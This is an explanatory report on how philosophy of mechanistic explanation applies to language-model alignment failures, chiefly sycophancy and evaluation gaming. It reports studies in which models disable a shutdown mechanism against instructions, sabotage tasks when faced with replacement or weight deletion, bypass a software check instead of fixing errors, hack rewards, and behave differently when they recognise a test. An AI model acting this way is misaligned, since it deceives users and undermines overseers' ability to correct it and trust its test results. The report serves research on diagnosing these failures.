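# What counts as a full mechanistic explanation of an alignment failure

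## What a mechanistic explanation is, and how language models are trained

A mechanistic explanation accounts for what a system does by describing its parts, what those parts do, and how their arrangement lets them produce the behavior. This is how physiologists explain the heartbeat and geneticists explain the copying of DNA. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability now try to explain artificial neural networks the same way.

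The networks discussed here are large language models, which take in text and produce more text, and which underlie products such as ChatGPT and Claude. An alignment failure occurs when such a model acts against the intentions of the people who built it or use it, even though it can do what they intended. The rest of this report discusses two such failures.

Sycophancy means agreeing with, praising or validating a user more than the facts warrant. For example, a model might correctly tell a user that the capital of Australia is Canberra. But when he asks again in a new conversation and adds that he is fairly sure it is Sydney, the model agrees with him.

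Evaluation gaming means that a model behaves differently because it believes it is being tested or graded. Suppose a developer gives a model a coding task in an obviously artificial folder that also contains the answer key. The model writes that this looks like a test and does not open the key. In an ordinary-looking project, the same model opens the key and copies from it. Evaluation awareness is a weaker condition. It means that a model represents or states that it is being tested, whether or not this changes its behavior.

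We can give several reasons why the model agreed with the user about Sydney. People who rated its earlier answers liked agreement, its training text is full of polite agreement, and some component inside the network carries the user's opinion into the reply. These may be competing explanations or parts of one explanation, and the philosophy of mechanisms has the tools for telling which.

### Parts, activities and organization

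Philosophers of biology developed the modern account of mechanistic explanation around 2000, as an alternative to the older view that explaining an event means deriving it from a law of nature. Biologists seldom derive events from laws. In *Explanation*, Bechtel and Abrahamsen searched journal article titles and found 302 that combined "mechanism" with "protein synthesis" and none that combined "law" with it.

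Most later work starts from the definition in *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000), which describes mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a set-up condition to an end condition. Its worked example is the first step of a nerve signal. At rest, the inside of a nerve cell is about 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside, and proteins in the cell's membrane called sodium channels are closed. When a positive change in voltage spreads along the cell, it repels a positively charged, corkscrew-shaped section of each channel, which rotates and opens a pore. Other sections of the protein fold into the pore, and their pattern of charges lets sodium through in preference to other ions. Sodium ions then flow in because they are more concentrated outside and the negative interior attracts them. This brings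 the inside of the cell to about 50 millivolts positive.

The swing in voltage is the phenomenon, the precisely described behavior to be explained. The parts are the membrane, the channels and the ions. The activities are repelling, rotating, opening and flowing. Organization covers arrangement and timing. The channel has to span the membrane, sodium has to be more plentiful outside, and the pore has to open before anything can pass. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts a clock with a heap of sand. A clock doesn't keep time if its wheels are rearranged, whereas the mass of the heap is just the sum of the masses of its grains, however they are arranged.

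Machamer and colleagues also require an explanation to specify the activities that connect the stages of a mechanism. If a mechanism runs from A to B to C, the explanation must say what A does to produce B and what B does to produce C. If nobody can name the specific activity for one of these steps, the explanation has a gap there.

Bechtel and Abrahamsen give a similar definition, with "operations" in place of activities, but they stress that an explanation is a representation people make of a mechanism in the world, and that people can get it wrong. A diagram of a circuit in a neural network, for example, is a claim about the network.

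Later philosophers loosened the definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), many now share a version that requires only parts that act and interact, and whose arrangement accounts for the phenomenon. This version drops the requirement of regularity, so it can cover a single incident in which a mechanism operates only once. It also doesn't require a purpose or tidy components. Hochstein, in *Mechanistic Mayhem*, stresses that the newer philosophers do not think of mechanisms as machines, and that the parts may be spread out, with blurred edges. A neural network would fit the older definition poorly.

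Mechanisms also nest inside one another. The opening of a sodium channel is part of the voltage swing, which is part of signaling between nerve cells, which is part of most of what a brain does. Carl Craver built his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain* on this idea, and Washington University in St. Louis's summary says the book views explanations in neuroscience as "descriptions of multilevel mechanisms". "Level" has a narrow meaning here, in which one thing is at a lower level than another if it is a working part of it. Size is not part of the definition, although a part can hardly be bigger than its whole. Povich and Craver remark in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence* that it makes no sense to ask whether hippocampi (a structure in the brain) are at a higher or lower level than horses, because the two are not components of one mechanism. They also distinguish levels from stages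 in a pathway. What neuroscientists call a "higher" visual area in the brain comes later in processing than a "lower" one but does not contain it.

### Looking inward and looking back

A constitutive explanation describes how a system's present parts produce its behavior, while an etiological explanation describes the past causes that gave the system that behavior. The terms go back to the philosopher Wesley Salmon, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates them with a balloon. The balloon expanded because somebody heated it (etiological) and because the molecules inside moved faster and struck the rubber harder (constitutive). Human memory is a closer parallel to a trained model. A complete explanation of how children develop the ability to recall episodes from their lives would not tell us how an adult brain stores an episode, and the reverse is also true.

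Both kinds of explanation cite causes, so both need a way to tell a cause from something that merely accompanies the effect. The most useful test comes from the philosopher James Woodward. His 2003 book *Making Things Happen* treats "the possibility of intervention and manipulation" as essential to causation and explanation, in the words of a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Roughly, C causes E if changing C in the right way would change E.

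The standard illustration is a barometer. A falling needle predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not bring one on, because low air pressure is responsible for both. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(X = x) for setting X to the value x by intervention, as opposed to finding it there. In his notation:

P(storm | needle low) > P(storm), but P(storm | do(needle low)) = P(storm).

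The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* spells out what "in the right way" means by listing Woodward's conditions on an intervention on X made to test whether X causes Y. The intervention must completely control X, cutting it off from its usual causes. It must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. It must not itself result from something that affects Y by another route. It must leave Y's other causes as they were. A doctor who gives patients a useless drug breaks the second condition if they recover because they were given a pill. Editing a prompt can break the same condition. Deleting the sentence "I'm fairly sure it's Sydney" removes the user's opinion, but it also makes the question shorter and less chatty, and either of those changes might alter the answer by itself.

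Interventions also help decide whether a part belongs to a mechanism. For example, blocking a nerve cell's sodium channels with a drug stops the nerve signal, and injecting current into the cell makes the channels respond. Craver counts a part as a component when the influence runs both ways like this. Povich and Craver concede that the test misses some components. The cylinder walls of a car engine don't change while the engine runs, and backup parts can be removed with no visible effect because others do the same work.

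### Sketches, possible mechanisms and actual ones

In 1952 the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that reproduce the electrical signal in the giant nerve fiber of the squid. The equations were accurate, drew partly on known physics, and fit many kinds of neuron in many species, but Hodgkin and Huxley denied that they had explained the signal. Craver agrees with them in *When mechanistic models explain*, and the distinctions he draws in giving his reasons can be applied almost unchanged to language models.

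A model that reproduces a system's behavior but includes nothing about its internals only describes the phenomenon. A mechanism sketch names some of the parts and activities but leaves gaps. It is honest to mark a gap with a question mark and dangerous to cover it with what Craver calls a filler term, such as "encode", "process" or "represent". These words are harmless as placeholders for future work, but they create "an illusion of understanding" if people forget that they are placeholders. The sentence "the model encodes the user's opinion and then produces an agreeable answer" sounds like a mechanism, but it explains little until somebody can say what does the encoding and how the result reaches the answer.

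A how-possibly model describes parts and activities that would produce the phenomenon if they existed. It can be false even when it is fully detailed, whereas a sketch is incomplete but can be accurate in what it includes. To account for the changes in the membrane, for example, Hodgkin and Huxley imagined "activation particles" moving about inside it, but no such particles exist. A how-actually model describes the parts that actually produce the phenomenon.

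What turned the sodium channel from a conjecture into an accepted part was the piling up of independent evidence. Researchers isolated the protein and sequenced it, recorded the current through single channels, altered the channel by mutation and blocked it with drugs. Each technique could mislead, but it would be odd if they all misled in the same direction. Craver also asks that a part exist under the conditions one wants to explain, and not merely under contrived laboratory ones. (Philosophers still argue over how much detail an explanation needs.)

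### How developers train a language model

The causal history of a language model is unusually well defined, at least for the company that trained it. The model begins as a network with random weights, which are the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its output. Training changes those weights in small steps, each of which makes some outputs more likely and others less likely. Training usually happens in several stages.

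In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. If the network gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its error is −log p, and the training program adjusts the weights to reduce that error. The model acquires most of its knowledge at this stage, along with a wide range of human behaviors, including flattery. The pretrained model continues text well but does not consistently answer questions.

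Supervised fine-tuning teaches a language model to answer requests. Developers collect requests paired with good replies, written by people or other models, and train the model to predict the replies.

Preference tuning uses judgments of which of two answers is better. In its classic form, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score that agrees with the comparisons. If answers A and B get the scores r(A) and r(B), the usual assumption is that

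P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a much higher score for A gives a probability close to one. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly. In both cases, the quantity that training increases is a statistical approximation of what raters liked, so it reflects what they should have liked only to the extent that they judged correctly.

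That adjustment step is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, some procedure scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Besides human preferences, the score can come from running a program against a set of tests, checking a mathematical answer, or using another model as a grader. The score, or reward, is a number in the training program, and its immediate effect is to change the model's weights. Nobody can tell from the training code alone whether the trained network represents anything about graders or rewards.

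### What is inside the network

Developers choose the network's architecture, including how many layers it has and how they connect, but training determines what those layers do. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, distinguish the structure that programmers specify from the structure that emerges in training, and they recommend studying the emergent structure as biologists study an organism. A constitutive explanation of sycophancy has to describe this learned structure.

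Nearly all current language models are versions of a design called the transformer. It turns each token of the input into a long list of numbers, a vector. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, often many dozens of them, and each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer does this:

x → x + (output of the attention heads), then x → x + (output of the feed-forward block).

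Each layer adds to the same running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Early layers affect later ones mainly through this stream. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. A sampling procedure picks one, and the computation runs again with that token appended.

Attention heads move information between positions in the text. For each token, a head scores that token and each one before it, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and uses those proportions to mix information from those positions into the current one. If the user's "Sydney" affects the reply several words later, attention must have carried the effect there. The feed-forward block works on each position separately. Researchers call its individual units neurons.

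Weights stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the numbers the network computes on a particular input, so they differ from one prompt to the next. They include the residual stream at every layer. Unlike a physiologist studying a brain, an experimenter can record every activation and overwrite any of them.

Layer 40 is a later stage than layer 10, like the later visual area, but not a higher level in the philosophers' sense. An attention head is at a lower level than the network's sycophantic answering only if it is a working part of that answering, and most heads may have little to do with it. Heads and neurons also may not be the right parts to look for. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) lists neurons, layers, circuits and patterns of activation as candidates. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*,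 doubt that a network has one true decomposition. They note that the obvious structural units often fail to match any clear role, which is why many researchers look instead for directions in the space of activations, each spread over many neurons.

Many current models produce a chain of thought, which is reasoning written out before the answer. Its tokens go back into the network as input, so the chain of thought can affect the answer, but it can also be a poor description of how the network reached that answer. When a model writes "this looks like a test" and then behaves well, the sentence is evidence about why it behaved well, but an investigator still has to find out whether the behavior would have changed without the sentence.

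### Why the repair depends on the cause

Craver defends the search for mechanisms on practical grounds, because someone who knows how a system works can predict what it would do under conditions nobody has tried. He cites experiments by the psychologist Daniel Povinelli in which chimpanzees used a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a small trap in its floor. Three of seven learned to insert the stick from the end farther from the peanut. They kept doing this after Povinelli turned the tube over so that the trap was on top and could catch nothing, so they had apparently learned the rule without learning why it worked.

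Developers sometimes know what influenced a model's output without knowing why. Kästner and Crook describe an image classifier, CLIP, that classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability testing had not predicted this. Knowing that the label influenced the result did not explain why it counted for more than the apple. Researchers then found units in the network that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

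The Sydney answer could need very different repairs depending on its cause. If raters favored agreeable answers, the developer should change the comparisons or the reward model. If the habit came from pretraining text and the later stages failed to remove it, fixing the reward model may achieve little, and new fine-tuning examples would probably work better. If the model had learned the fact only weakly and treated the user's confidence as evidence, the error comes partly from ignorance, and training the model to contradict people would introduce a new kind of error. An engineer who had found the internal parts responsible could suppress them while the model runs, however they arose, at the risk of damaging other things those parts do.

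Misdiagnosing the cause of evaluation gaming can make matters worse. Suppose a developer sees a model copy from an answer key during a test and trains it not to, using many more tests of the same recognizable kind. If the model copied because it had never learned that copying was not allowed, this may well work. But if its behavior already depends on whether the situation looks like a test, the same training may teach it to be careful in tests and leave its behavior elsewhere unchanged, while the developer's test results would show success.

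## Describing the failure that needs explaining

People often describe a failure badly, which can mislead an investigation before anyone looks for a cause. In one case, models working on math problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, although their instructions told them to allow it. The models were apparently unsure which instruction to follow, though the behavior looked like self-preservation. It disappeared once researchers told them that the shutdown instruction took priority over finishing the problems. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, collects ten such cases where alarming behavior turned out to have a fairly innocent explanation.

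The description "the model tried to preserve itself" already assumes a motive. A better one would leave the motive open and state the action, the conditions and the frequency. For example, the model disables the shutdown mechanism in a certain share of runs when its instructions are both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown.

### Lumping and splitting

Craver warns of two errors at this stage. A lumping error treats several phenomena as one, and a splitting error treats one phenomenon as several.

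*Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting* uses memory as its example of lumping. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from H.M., a patient with epilepsy. Afterwards H.M. could not form lasting memories of facts and events, but he could still learn new skills with practice. From his case and animal studies, researchers concluded that these two kinds of memory, called declarative and procedural, have distinct mechanisms. There was therefore no single mechanism of memory to find.

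Splitting means treating one phenomenon as two. For example, suppose one team studies why a model agrees with a user who names the wrong capital for a country, and another studies why it agrees with a user who gives the wrong date for a battle. If the same parts of the network produce both errors, the teams are studying the same phenomenon, and each may overlook evidence the other has found.

Nobody can rule out either error without knowing something about the mechanism, so the first description has to be provisional.

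### Sycophancy is more than one behavior

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, tested whether "sycophancy" is a lumping error. Let c be the answer the user claims, y the model's answer and y* the correct one. They defined three behaviors:

- Sycophantic agreement: y = c, but c ≠ y*.
- Genuine agreement: y = c, and c = y*.
- Sycophantic praise: exaggerated praise of the user, whether or not he is right.

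If a user says that 18 − 12 is 5, and the model agrees and calls him brilliant, the reply counts as both sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise.

The researchers used simple arithmetic and eight sets of factual questions, such as which country a city is in. They independently varied whether the user's claim was true and whether praise was present. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, so that agreeing with the user out of ignorance wouldn't count as sycophancy.

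For each behavior they recorded the residual stream h at the end of a sentence, averaged it over examples with and without the behavior, and took the difference:

w = mean(h with the behavior) − mean(h without it).

This gives a direction in activation space. In the main model, Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were nearly identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). At that depth the network distinguished agreement from disagreement, but not agreement with a truth from agreement with an error. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07, though the two directions partly converged again after layer 30. The direction for praise had a similarity below 0.2 with both throughout. For both kinds of agreement, a score based on w in layers 20 to 30 ranked a random example of the behavior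 above a random example without it more than 97 percent of the time.

A network might contain separate directions without using them separately. Vennemeyer and colleagues tested this with steering, which means adding a multiple of w to the residual stream while the model runs. If one mechanism produced all three behaviors, steering along one direction should change all of them. Averaged over the layers of Qwen3-30B, steering along the sycophantic-agreement direction changed the rate of that behavior by 16.6 percentage points, while the larger of the changes in the other two behaviors averaged 1.0 point. The separation was less clean in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering along the praise direction changed the rate of praise by 38.8 points, with a side effect of 7.9 points.

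Because of the filter, the unsteered model almost never agreed with a false claim, so these numbers are mostly evidence that researchers can induce the behaviors separately, and weaker evidence about how sycophancy arises by itself. A harder test used common misconceptions, such as a user's suggestion that there is a secret military base under the Denver airport. In this test, the unsteered model endorsed false claims in 49.8 percent of its outputs, and steering sycophantic agreement still affected that behavior 4.5 times as much as the others.

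The results were mixed in arguments over several turns. The sycophantic-agreement direction made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for the genuine-agreement direction, but the two had similar effects on how often it changed sides (0.14 and 0.10). Sycophantic agreement also always involves a false statement and genuine agreement a true one, so the direction that separates them may partly track falsehood. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave the relation to honesty open.

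Still, it would be surprising after this if a single mechanism produced both flattery and false agreement. A developer who trains away flattery shouldn't assume that this will also remove the Sydney answer, and one who suppresses agreement in general may suppress correct agreement too. Sycophantic agreement may need to be divided further, because Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, found that different attention heads are involved when a user states an opinion and when the user only asks "Are you sure?"

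### What people mean by evaluation gaming

The sentence "the model knew it was a test" can refer to any of six things.

| Behavior | Definition |
|---|---|
| Recognizing a test | The model represents that someone is testing it. |
| Saying so | It writes this down, usually in its chain of thought. |
| Evaluation gaming | It behaves differently because it takes itself to be in a test or under a grader's eye. |
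| Reward-seeking | It represents a grader and adapts its behavior to what it believes the grader rewards. |
| Reward hacking | It scores well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. |
| Reasoning about oversight | It reasons about grading or monitoring that lies outside the task as presented. Some researchers call this metagaming. |

None of these implies the next one in the table.

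Models can recognize a test without saying so, so *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats written remarks about testing as a lower bound on awareness. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic monitored the activations of its model Claude Opus 4.8 during training and found signs of unspoken awareness of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled episodes.

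A model can also write that it is in a test without this clearly affecting what it does. *SayDo* (2026) describes a model that controlled a simulated robot and was instructed to pour something hazardous. The model wrote that this was a simulated evaluation and that the correct behavior might be to refuse. It then noted that the operator's instruction was explicit, guessed that the evaluation "probably wants the pour done", and poured. The instruction alone might have led it to pour. Across the study's hazardous tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39 percent of the others. Suspicion may have made it more careful, but the most blatant hazards may also have prompted both suspicion and refusal.

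Recognizing a test can make a model behave worse. *Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026) put Google's Gemini models in 17 simulated scenarios with an incentive to sabotage something, and the models misbehaved in about 2 to 3 percent of runs. Recognizing the test usually made them safer, but sometimes they concluded that the scenario was testing their ability to deceive and misbehaved in order to pass. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls this "reverse eval awareness".

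Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware* sorts such cases by what Gemini took the situation to be. Gemini acted unethically less often when its reasoning described a trap or a safety test, and more often when it described a puzzle or a simulation without consequences. In one run it noted that it was facing a classic test of AI ethics, but then manipulated the data while admiring "an incredibly clever puzzle". These are correlations between what the model wrote and what it did, and the researchers say they have no direct causal evidence. But if a model misbehaves because it is playing along with a fiction, it has changed its behavior without trying to please a grader, so evaluation gaming does not imply reward-seeking.

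Whether a model misbehaves more or less when it suspects its situation is artificial matters to anyone who uses the test results. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), a study of an Anthropic model, separates awareness of a simulation from awareness of an alignment test for this reason. A model that thinks nothing is real may misbehave more in the test than it would in use, whereas one that recognises an alignment test may misbehave less.

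Reward-seeking is hard to see when the grader rewards what the developer wants, because the model then behaves well and hacks nothing. It becomes visible when the grader rewards something else. Højmark and colleagues asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for an odd number, but included a stray block of metadata in the prompt describing a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. Reward hacking, by contrast, doesn't require the model to think about graders at all. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a companion post, gives the example of a model that has picked up a habit of marking difficult software tests as "skip".

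Reasoning about oversight is a broader category than awareness of being in an alignment test, and confusing the two would distort the findings of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI. They followed o3 through a part of training meant to improve its capabilities. In alignment tests, the share of runs in which o3 mentioned being in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. In capability tests this share stayed at zero, but the broader reasoning about oversight increased in both kinds of test. In one scenario, where the model could hide power-seeking survey answers from a safety board, this reasoning increased with no significant net change in its rate of misbehavior.

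Some disagreements about these behaviors are partly about words. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". A reflex continues even when it is no longer rewarded, while a model pursuing reward would change its behavior. A critic objected that models demonstrably adapt to what they believe the grader wants, citing the work by Højmark and colleagues. The blogger replied that he already accepted this. They still disagreed about how often each kind of behavior occurs in everyday use, a question that data could settle.

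### Why this rather than that

According to an old story, a priest asked Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton said that was where the money was. The priest wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than working for a living, but Sutton explained why he chose banks over grocery stores.

In a question of the form "why P rather than Q?", philosophers call Q the contrast. A good answer cites something that differs between the case where P happens and the case where Q would, and leaves out anything common to both. "Why did the model say Sydney?" contains at least three such questions.

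**Why Sydney rather than Canberra?** This question contrasts the wrong answer with the correct one, so the explanation has to say what made the model give the wrong one. The contrast needs careful wording, as an experiment by Chen and colleagues illustrates. They asked a multiple-choice question to which the model correctly answered D, helium. When they added a user's opinion that the answer was B, the model switched to B, hydrogen. In a third version, they left out the opinion and swapped the labels so that B stood for helium, and the model again answered B. The failure to explain is that the model said hydrogen rather than helium, because "B rather than D" also describes its correct answer in the third version.

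**Why this model rather than its predecessor?** If both versions got the same prompt and only the new one said Sydney, the wording of the prompt can't be the whole explanation. Something the developer changed between versions must also have contributed, but developers usually change many things at once. Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues gave Gemini models coding tasks in Google's own alignment research code, where a model with bad aims could sabotage safeguards. Their paper, *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro needed less nudging to scheme than 3.0 Pro. One of the researchers, when asked about a similar increase in scheming-related reasoning, suspected a mixture of greater capability, weaker alignment and more willingness to role-play, in unknown proportions.

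**Why did the model fail with this prompt rather than a neutral one?** The weights are the same in both cases, so training alone cannot explain the difference. The explanation has to start from the words that changed. In one of the *Gram* scenarios, Gemini had to summarize a budget spreadsheet containing a recommendation to replace Gemini. When an automated investigator removed a sentence about wiping the model's weights, the sabotage rate fell from 6.2 to 0.2 percent.

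### One event or a tendency

The failure to be explained may be a single event, such as a model telling a user that Australia's capital is Sydney, or a tendency, such as a model endorsing wrong claims about capitals in a third of conversations. Establishing a tendency takes different evidence from establishing a single event.

For an event, investigators need the full transcript, the exact version of the model, and the files and tools it could use. With these they can rerun the episode and change one thing at a time. If the model interacted with live websites, an exact rerun may be impossible.

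For a tendency they need a defined set of situations and enough runs. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a task in which the model Kimi K2 Thinking had to commit a file to a software library, but existing errors in the library blocked it. In 13 percent of runs the model found a way around the check instead of fixing the errors. If a failure has probability p in each independent run, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

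1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a model fails with probability 0.13 on each independent try, a tester who runs 10 tries has about a 75 percent chance of seeing a failure, so about one tester in four would see nothing wrong. A single transcript of a failure shows only that the rate is above zero. An Anthropic report on models that secretly sabotage research presents the clearest transcript of each behavior first, then nearby cases and estimates of frequency.

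A single rate can also wrongly group different failures together. The 2 to 3 percent rate in *Gram* combines runs in which Gemini was acting out a role with runs in which it pursued a legitimate goal too aggressively. The rate also depends on the set-up, and rose to as much as 8 percent when the automated auditor was trying to provoke misbehavior.

Explaining why a model tends to fail may not fully explain a particular failure. Because a language model samples its tokens, the same prompt can produce a failure in one run and not in the next, and there may be no deeper reason for the difference than an unlucky draw. But there is a deeper reason why the failure rate is 13 percent rather than almost zero.

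The following description of the Sydney case, with invented numbers, would be precise enough to explain. This version of the model answers certain questions about capitals correctly when the user offers no opinion. On those questions, it gives the user's wrong answer in 30 percent of runs if he says he is fairly sure of it, and in fewer than 1 percent if he doesn't mention it.

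## Which question each kind of account answers

An interpretability account of the Sydney answer cites parts of the network and what they compute. A training-data account cites the examples or training stages from which the model learned to agree. An incentive account cites what the training process rewarded, and a motive account cites what the model believed and was trying to achieve. The easiest way to tell them apart is to ask what we would change to fix the failure under each one.

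| Account | Question | What it might cite for sycophancy | Change that should reduce sycophancy if the account is right | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | How does the network turn the user's opinion into an agreeing answer? | Attention heads that carry "Sydney" into the reply, and a direction that favors agreement | Disabling those parts while the model runs | Why training produced those parts |
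| Training-data | What did the model learn this from? | Polite agreement in the pretraining text, or fine-tuning replies that gave in to the user | Retraining without those examples | How the trained network does it |
| Incentive | Why did training favor agreeing over correcting? | Raters who preferred agreeable answers | Retraining with judgments that favor correction | Where the first agreeable answers came from, and which parts now produce them |
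| Motive | What was the model trying to do when it agreed? | A belief that Canberra is right, and an aim of pleasing the user | Convincing the model that this user would be pleased by a correction | Where the belief and the aim came from, and what in the network they consist of |

Training-data and incentive accounts are easy to confuse because preference tuning uses examples that people have judged. Suppose a rater compares a reply that agrees with a user's false claim about Sydney with one that corrects it, and picks the agreeable reply. The model learns from the example, but the rater's choice is what rewards agreement. A developer could separate the effect of the examples from the effect of the choices by keeping every question and reply and reversing the raters' choices. If the retrained model no longer agreed with wrong users, exposure to agreeable replies alone could not have produced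 the habit. In pretraining there is less to separate, because the rule for measuring error is the same for every text.

A motive account also has to show that the model has the beliefs and aims it cites. Two different motives could produce the Sydney answer. The model might believe Canberra is correct but say Sydney to please the user, or it might be aiming at the truth and treat the user's confidence as evidence. Williams and colleagues point out that philosophers still dispute whether even the most advanced models have beliefs and intentions, and cite an argument by the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann that a state carrying information is a belief only if the system uses it to guide appropriate behavior.

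Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt a similar test from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. A pattern of activations represents a property of the input if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. A pattern that represents "the user thinks it is Sydney" should vary with what the user thinks, and the model should agree less when an experimenter removes it. Copying the pattern into a conversation where the user gave no opinion should make the model act as if he had said Sydney. Passing all three tests would show only that the pattern represents the user's opinion, and a motive account would still need evidence of a wish to please him.

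### Older schemes for sorting such questions

In 1961 the biologist Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler in New Hampshire had started south on the night of August 25. He gave four causes. The warbler eats insects and would starve there in winter, and its species had evolved a genetic disposition to migrate. Its body was also responding to the shortening days, and a cold air mass had passed over that day. Mayr called the first two causes, the evolutionary ones, ultimate and the last two proximate.

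The user's remark about Sydney plays the same role as the cold air, but it is less clear what corresponds to evolution. If the weights correspond to the warbler's genes, all of training is an ultimate cause, and Mayr's distinction cannot separate data from incentives. But training also changes a single network through what it encounters, as upbringing changes an animal, and biologists usually count upbringing as a proximate cause.

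The ethologist Niko Tinbergen avoided this problem in 1963 by asking about development and evolution separately. His four questions about a behavior were what causes it now, how it develops in the individual, what it contributes to survival and how it evolved. *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) adapts these questions to machines. Development includes the choice of training data and the machine's own experience, as when a trading program learns odd short-term strategies from the market's responses. Function, which replaces survival value, is what the behavior does for the people and institutions that use the machine, and it affects which machines developers copy and which they abandon. Evolution covers the history of designs, including early choices about microprocessors that still shape computers.

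On this scheme, "incentive" can mean two things. A reward given during training belongs to development because it changes a particular network, while the commercial advantage of an agreeable product belongs to function. Rahwan and colleagues mention that websites may go out of business if they do not optimize for engagement, and chatbot companies could face similar pressure. The two incentives can conflict. For example, a company might pay its raters to favor blunt corrections while its customers leave for a more flattering competitor.

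Tinbergen's scheme has no separate category for motives, which would presumably fall under present causes. But it does prompt investigators to ask about a model's predecessors, which they could easily overlook. If a developer trained the new model on an older model's answers, the new one could have learned its sycophancy from them, and investigators would then have to explain how the older model became sycophantic. Rahwan and colleagues say that learning and evolutionary history can each explain a bird's song, and that a complete understanding needs both.

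In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguishes three levels of analysis for systems that process information. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates them with a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds. At the algorithmic level, it represents prices in some notation, such as decimal, and follows a procedure, such as adding the last digits first and carrying. At the implementation level, gears or circuits carry out the procedure. Marr's levels are three descriptions of one machine, whereas Craver's levels relate a whole to its working parts.

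People who apply Marr's levels to neural networks disagree about what belongs at the implementation level. He et al. put circuits, layers and attention heads there. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the level for the matrix multiplications and the chips that perform them, and they say researchers already know essentially everything about these. They note that a full record of the multiplications for one prompt would prove that the network gives the output it does. Such a record would not help anyone understand why the model says "Sydney".

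At the computational level, an investigator has to say what the system's function is. If the model's function is to answer correctly, the Sydney answer is a malfunction. If its function is to produce answers that users approve of, the model worked. He et al. face the same problem with deception by AI systems, and list "What is considered success vs. failure?" among the computational questions. They think interpretability research has neglected this level. But studying the network more closely may not settle what its function is, because the function its developers intended can differ from the one that training promoted, and in alignment failures it often does.

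Marr's levels mostly divide the interpretability account into parts. Motives could appear in the upper two levels, which describe what the model computes and what it represents. He et al. include a little of a system's history by asking which objectives shaped its functions, but the scheme has no place for a particular training example.

The philosopher Fred Dretske drew a distinction in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) that suits trained networks better. When a room cools, a metal strip in the thermostat bends and closes a circuit, which starts the furnace. The drop in temperature is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is whatever made the bending strip start the furnace rather than ring a doorbell, in this case an electrician's wiring.

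In the Sydney case, the user's remark triggered the failure, and training made the model prone to respond that way. An experimenter can study the trigger without retraining the model, by varying the prompt while the weights stay fixed. Kästner and Crook discuss a method called LIME, which estimates how much each feature of an input mattered to a particular classification. A similar method might show that the words "fairly sure" mattered, but it would not show why, as with the paper label on the apple.

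Long conversations blur the distinction between what triggers a behavior and what makes the model respond to the trigger that way. An instruction at the start to be supportive may affect how the model responds to a false claim fifty messages later. The instruction is part of the input, like a trigger, but it also shapes how the model responds to later messages.

Dretske used the distinction to explain how reasons can cause behavior. In his view, learning can give an internal state control over behavior because of what the state indicates, so the state's meaning helps explain the behavior. If training linked an internal state to agreement because the state indicated the user's opinion, Dretske could say that the state's meaning helps explain why the model agrees. A motive account would then depend partly on training history. Harding's conditions concern only the present network, so someone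 who thinks they are sufficient could say what the state represents without knowing how it arose.

### Does reward explain why one model is sycophantic?

People often say that training "selects for" agreement. This comparison with natural selection raises a problem for incentive accounts, because philosophers disagree about whether selection explains the traits of individuals.

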